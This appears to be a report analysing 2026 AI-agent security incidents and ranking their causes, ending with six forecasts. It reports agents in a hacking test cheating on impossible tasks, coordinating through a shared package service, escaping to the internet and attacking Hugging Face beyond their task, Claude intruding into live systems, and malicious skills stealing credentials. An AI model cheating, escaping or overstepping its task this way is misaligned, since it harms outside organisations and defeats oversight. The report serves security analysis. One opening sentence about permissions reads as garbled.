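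The security agencies warned in May that organisations often give agents too much access. RK (2026) writes in *AI agents are exposing a security gap* that developers give agents broad credentials because this is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and that the agents then keep the same permissions in live use. A better AI model would not narrow those permissions. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but its explanation fits the cost model, since narrowing permissions takes engineering time.

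### Add-ons and connected software

The history of agent add-ons is unusually direct evidence that customers and developers prefer more capable add-ons to safer ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs, one of which is ChatGPT Plugins, introduced by OpenAI in 2023. Plugins ran on their developers' servers and could perform only the operations they had declared, and OpenAI reviewed each one before publication. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. The paper attributes the failure to the programming skill that plugins required and to how little they could do.

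Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads when it needs them. Anyone can write one, and several dozen products now support the format. The major community marketplaces carry hundreds of thousands of skills without requiring a security review. After a user approves a skill once, it can keep its permissions indefinitely. Depending on the product, the same skill may run inside a sandbox or with full access to the user's computer.

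Attackers were quick to exploit agent skills. In February 2026, one campaign placed at least 1,184 malicious skills in a single marketplace to steal passwords and other credentials. In July, another campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and collected access keys from programmers' computers. The number of victims may be much smaller, since one programmer can install several skills and an installation doesn't always lead to a theft.

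The plugins may have failed only because users disliked their narrow range of functions, not because users objected to security reviews. If so, marketplaces could review skills at little commercial cost. Because of this possibility, add-ons score 2 rather than 3 for the lack of a cheap limit.

Connected business software carries a similar risk even when it isn't an add-on for an agent. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the agents got in through flaws in outside software for administration and sales, and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that the information was limited, that model weights, source code and customers'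 conversations were safe, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. The two companies agree that the agents got in through outside software, though Cathedral benefits from making the intrusion look serious and Anthropic from making it look minor.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside apps to company systems is an enormous problem for everyone. Anthropic had this weakness even though it has more reason than most companies to take security seriously. But the flaws were in ordinary office software, so the case is better evidence about connections in general than about agent capabilities.

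### Attacks on agents, attacks using agents, and misconduct

Commercial value best explains attacks on agents, such as malicious skills and prompt injection. Attackers exploit access that vendors left in place because customers wanted it.

Commercial value is a weaker explanation for attacks carried out with agents, because the attackers choose the tools and permissions. The example that best supports the thesis is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude and Claude Code for 80% to 90% of the work, including scanning networks and writing programs to break into them. They presented the requests as security testing and split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic could hardly have removed the abilities the attackers used, since programmers pay for Claude Code to write and run programs.

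Many recent attackers depend less on any vendor's product. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a 24 November report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Since September, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agent software built for authorised security testing. The attackers ran it on cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Vendors can't control an open model once someone has downloaded it, though they can try to detect resellers.

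The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Security debt, such as forgotten keys and unpatched software, therefore explains these attacks better than the product definition of any agent. Companies tolerated these weaknesses when finding them took a skilled person's time, but agents have made the search easier. The rise in exploitation is also recent. Three weeks before the NCSC described a marked rise, its chief executive predicted an unprecedented increase in incidents, and Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed more exploitation to match the many newly discovered flaws.

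The thesis only partly explains agents' own misconduct. For example, the largest case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

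Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them got onto the internet, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

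The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

No customer had bought these agents, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards to measure the models accurately, so product definition can't explain why the protection was missing. Two details still resemble the commercial pattern. The agents escaped through a service that OpenAI provided so they could install software, which commercial coding agents also need to do. The prototype was also unusually persistent, a trait customers pay for when they leave an agent working overnight. OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but capable of amplifying misalignment.

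METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for the investigation, but its evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI confirmed METR's count of the attackers.

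Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' live systems, the earliest in April 2026. Google and Meta had similar cases that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that in most of these incidents the models used basic methods, such as trying exposed credentials. Carelessness at one company is unlikely to explain incidents at four competing developers.

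### The incident record and what it leaves out

The table places the main incidents in the ranking.

| Date | Incident | Kind | Where it falls in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed Nov 2025 | Spies use Claude Code | Attack using agents | Coding agents, outsiders |
| Before Jun 2026 | Coding agent deletes a live database | Misconduct | Damaging actions, coding agents |
| Feb 2026 | 1,184 malicious skills | Attack on agents | Add-ons |
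| From Apr 2026 | Claude enters three organisations' systems | Misconduct | Outsiders |
| Jul 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Misconduct | Outsiders, unattended sessions |
| Jul 2026 | Malicious skills with 1.7 million installations | Attack on agents | Add-ons, coding agents |
| From Sep 2026 | Attacks reported by the NCSC | Attack using agents | Outsiders |
| Oct 2026 | Cathedral enters Anthropic's business systems | Attack using agents | Third-party connections |

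Outsiders appear in the eight incidents as often as expected from the ranking, although several of those cases involved tests or criminals rather than a product's default settings. Damaging actions inside permitted systems, which share the top score, appear only once. Add-ons and connections score lower but account for three incidents, including the largest attack on agents. In June, Neelou and colleagues similarly found that confirmed attacks came mostly through marketplaces, connectors and software packages, while most prompt injection attacks were still demonstrations by researchers.

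One explanation is that the ranking is wrong, perhaps because criminals prefer a route that reaches thousands of people at once. Another is that damaging actions are common but hard to detect. A malicious skill leaves a file that security companies can find and count, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier looks like an employee's mistake. Companies also have little reason to announce that their own agent deleted something.

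There is good evidence that many incidents go unnoticed. According to The Deep View, none of the three organisations Claude broke into had detected the intrusion. They learned of it only because Anthropic checked its old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that had not checked would have a cleaner public record. The NCSC's figures may miss quieter attackers, because the attack software it describes is noisy and easy to detect.

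METR has asked AI companies to log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, preferably by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. A similar log for commercial agents would show whether damaging actions are rare or just unreported. Until one exists, the evidence for ranking outsiders and coding agents high is stronger than the evidence for ranking damaging actions first.

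### Willison's "challenger disaster"

Willison predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, because of a fault in its seals that engineers knew about. Earlier flights had survived the same fault, which made it seem tolerable. Programmers who run coding agents with broad access and have never had a serious loss may be making the same mistake.

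The prediction should count as correct only if a coding agent is central to the disaster, the cause is a weakness that people knew about and tolerated, and the harm is too serious for the industry to ignore.

The July skills campaign meets the first two. It stole credentials from programmers' computers through marketplaces whose lack of review was well known. But there is no public total for the losses, and the campaign had far less effect than a shuttle disaster. The Hugging Face break-in shocked the industry, and OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, but the agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards off, and nobody had attacked a programmer's coding agent.

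As of 5 December 2026, Willison's prediction has not come true, though it was about half right. He was right that tolerated weaknesses would lead to a serious incident, but the worst one came from inside an AI company. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. Whether he was may not be clear until well into 2027, since the public learned of Claude's April break-in only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

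### Six forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The six forecasts below are this report's own, and their probabilities are judgements based on the ranking and the incident record. None predicts the number of attacks using agents, because the thesis has few implications for attackers who choose their own tools. NCSC's *Cyber chief* makes an official forecast of that kind, warning in November 2026 that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

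1. Through the end of 2028, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will respond to a security failure by withdrawing email access, file access or code execution for more than 30 days from an agent sold for that capability, unless a government or court requires it. Probability: 90%. So far both companies have patched flaws and changed settings while keeping such capabilities on sale. A single voluntary withdrawal of that length would refute the forecast and count heavily against the thesis.

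2. During 2027, at least one campaign of malicious agent add-ons will exceed the 1.7 million installations of July 2026. Probability: 70%. The marketplaces are growing, and the major ones had no compulsory review in 2026. The forecast fails if security companies report no campaign of that size by the end of March 2028. If marketplaces had introduced reviews in the meantime without losing many users, add-ons would turn out to have had a cheap limit all along.

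3. By the end of 2028, an agent in ordinary commercial use will cause a publicly documented loss of at least $10 million by deleting, changing or paying for something, without stealing data. Probability: 50%. Companies are giving agents more power over live systems, but many will keep such losses quiet. The forecast fails if no such loss is public by the deadline. That result would be much stronger evidence against the ranking if data thefts of the same size had become public by then.

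4. By the end of 2027, Anthropic will make auto mode the default in Claude Code for Enterprise customers, as it has for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Probability: 70%. Large companies also want agents that work for hours without stopping. If new Enterprise sessions still require manual approval by default at the end of 2027, the forecast fails, and cautious customers probably have more influence over vendors than the thesis allows.

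5. By the end of March 2028, at least one AI developer will disclose that its agents broke into an outside organisation's systems without permission during 2027. Probability: 85%. Four developers had cases in 2026, and persistence remains useful to customers. The forecast fails if no developer discloses a case by that date. Silence would be reassuring only if the developers had also published thorough searches of their records.

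6. By the end of 2028, a court in the United States, Britain or the European Union will order an agent vendor to compensate someone who had no contract with it for a loss its agent caused. Probability: 20%. Most such losses are small and hard to trace, and lawsuits are slow. If no court has made such an order by the deadline, the forecast fails. If one has, vendors may begin to bear more of the harm to outsiders, and that row of the ranking should lose a point.
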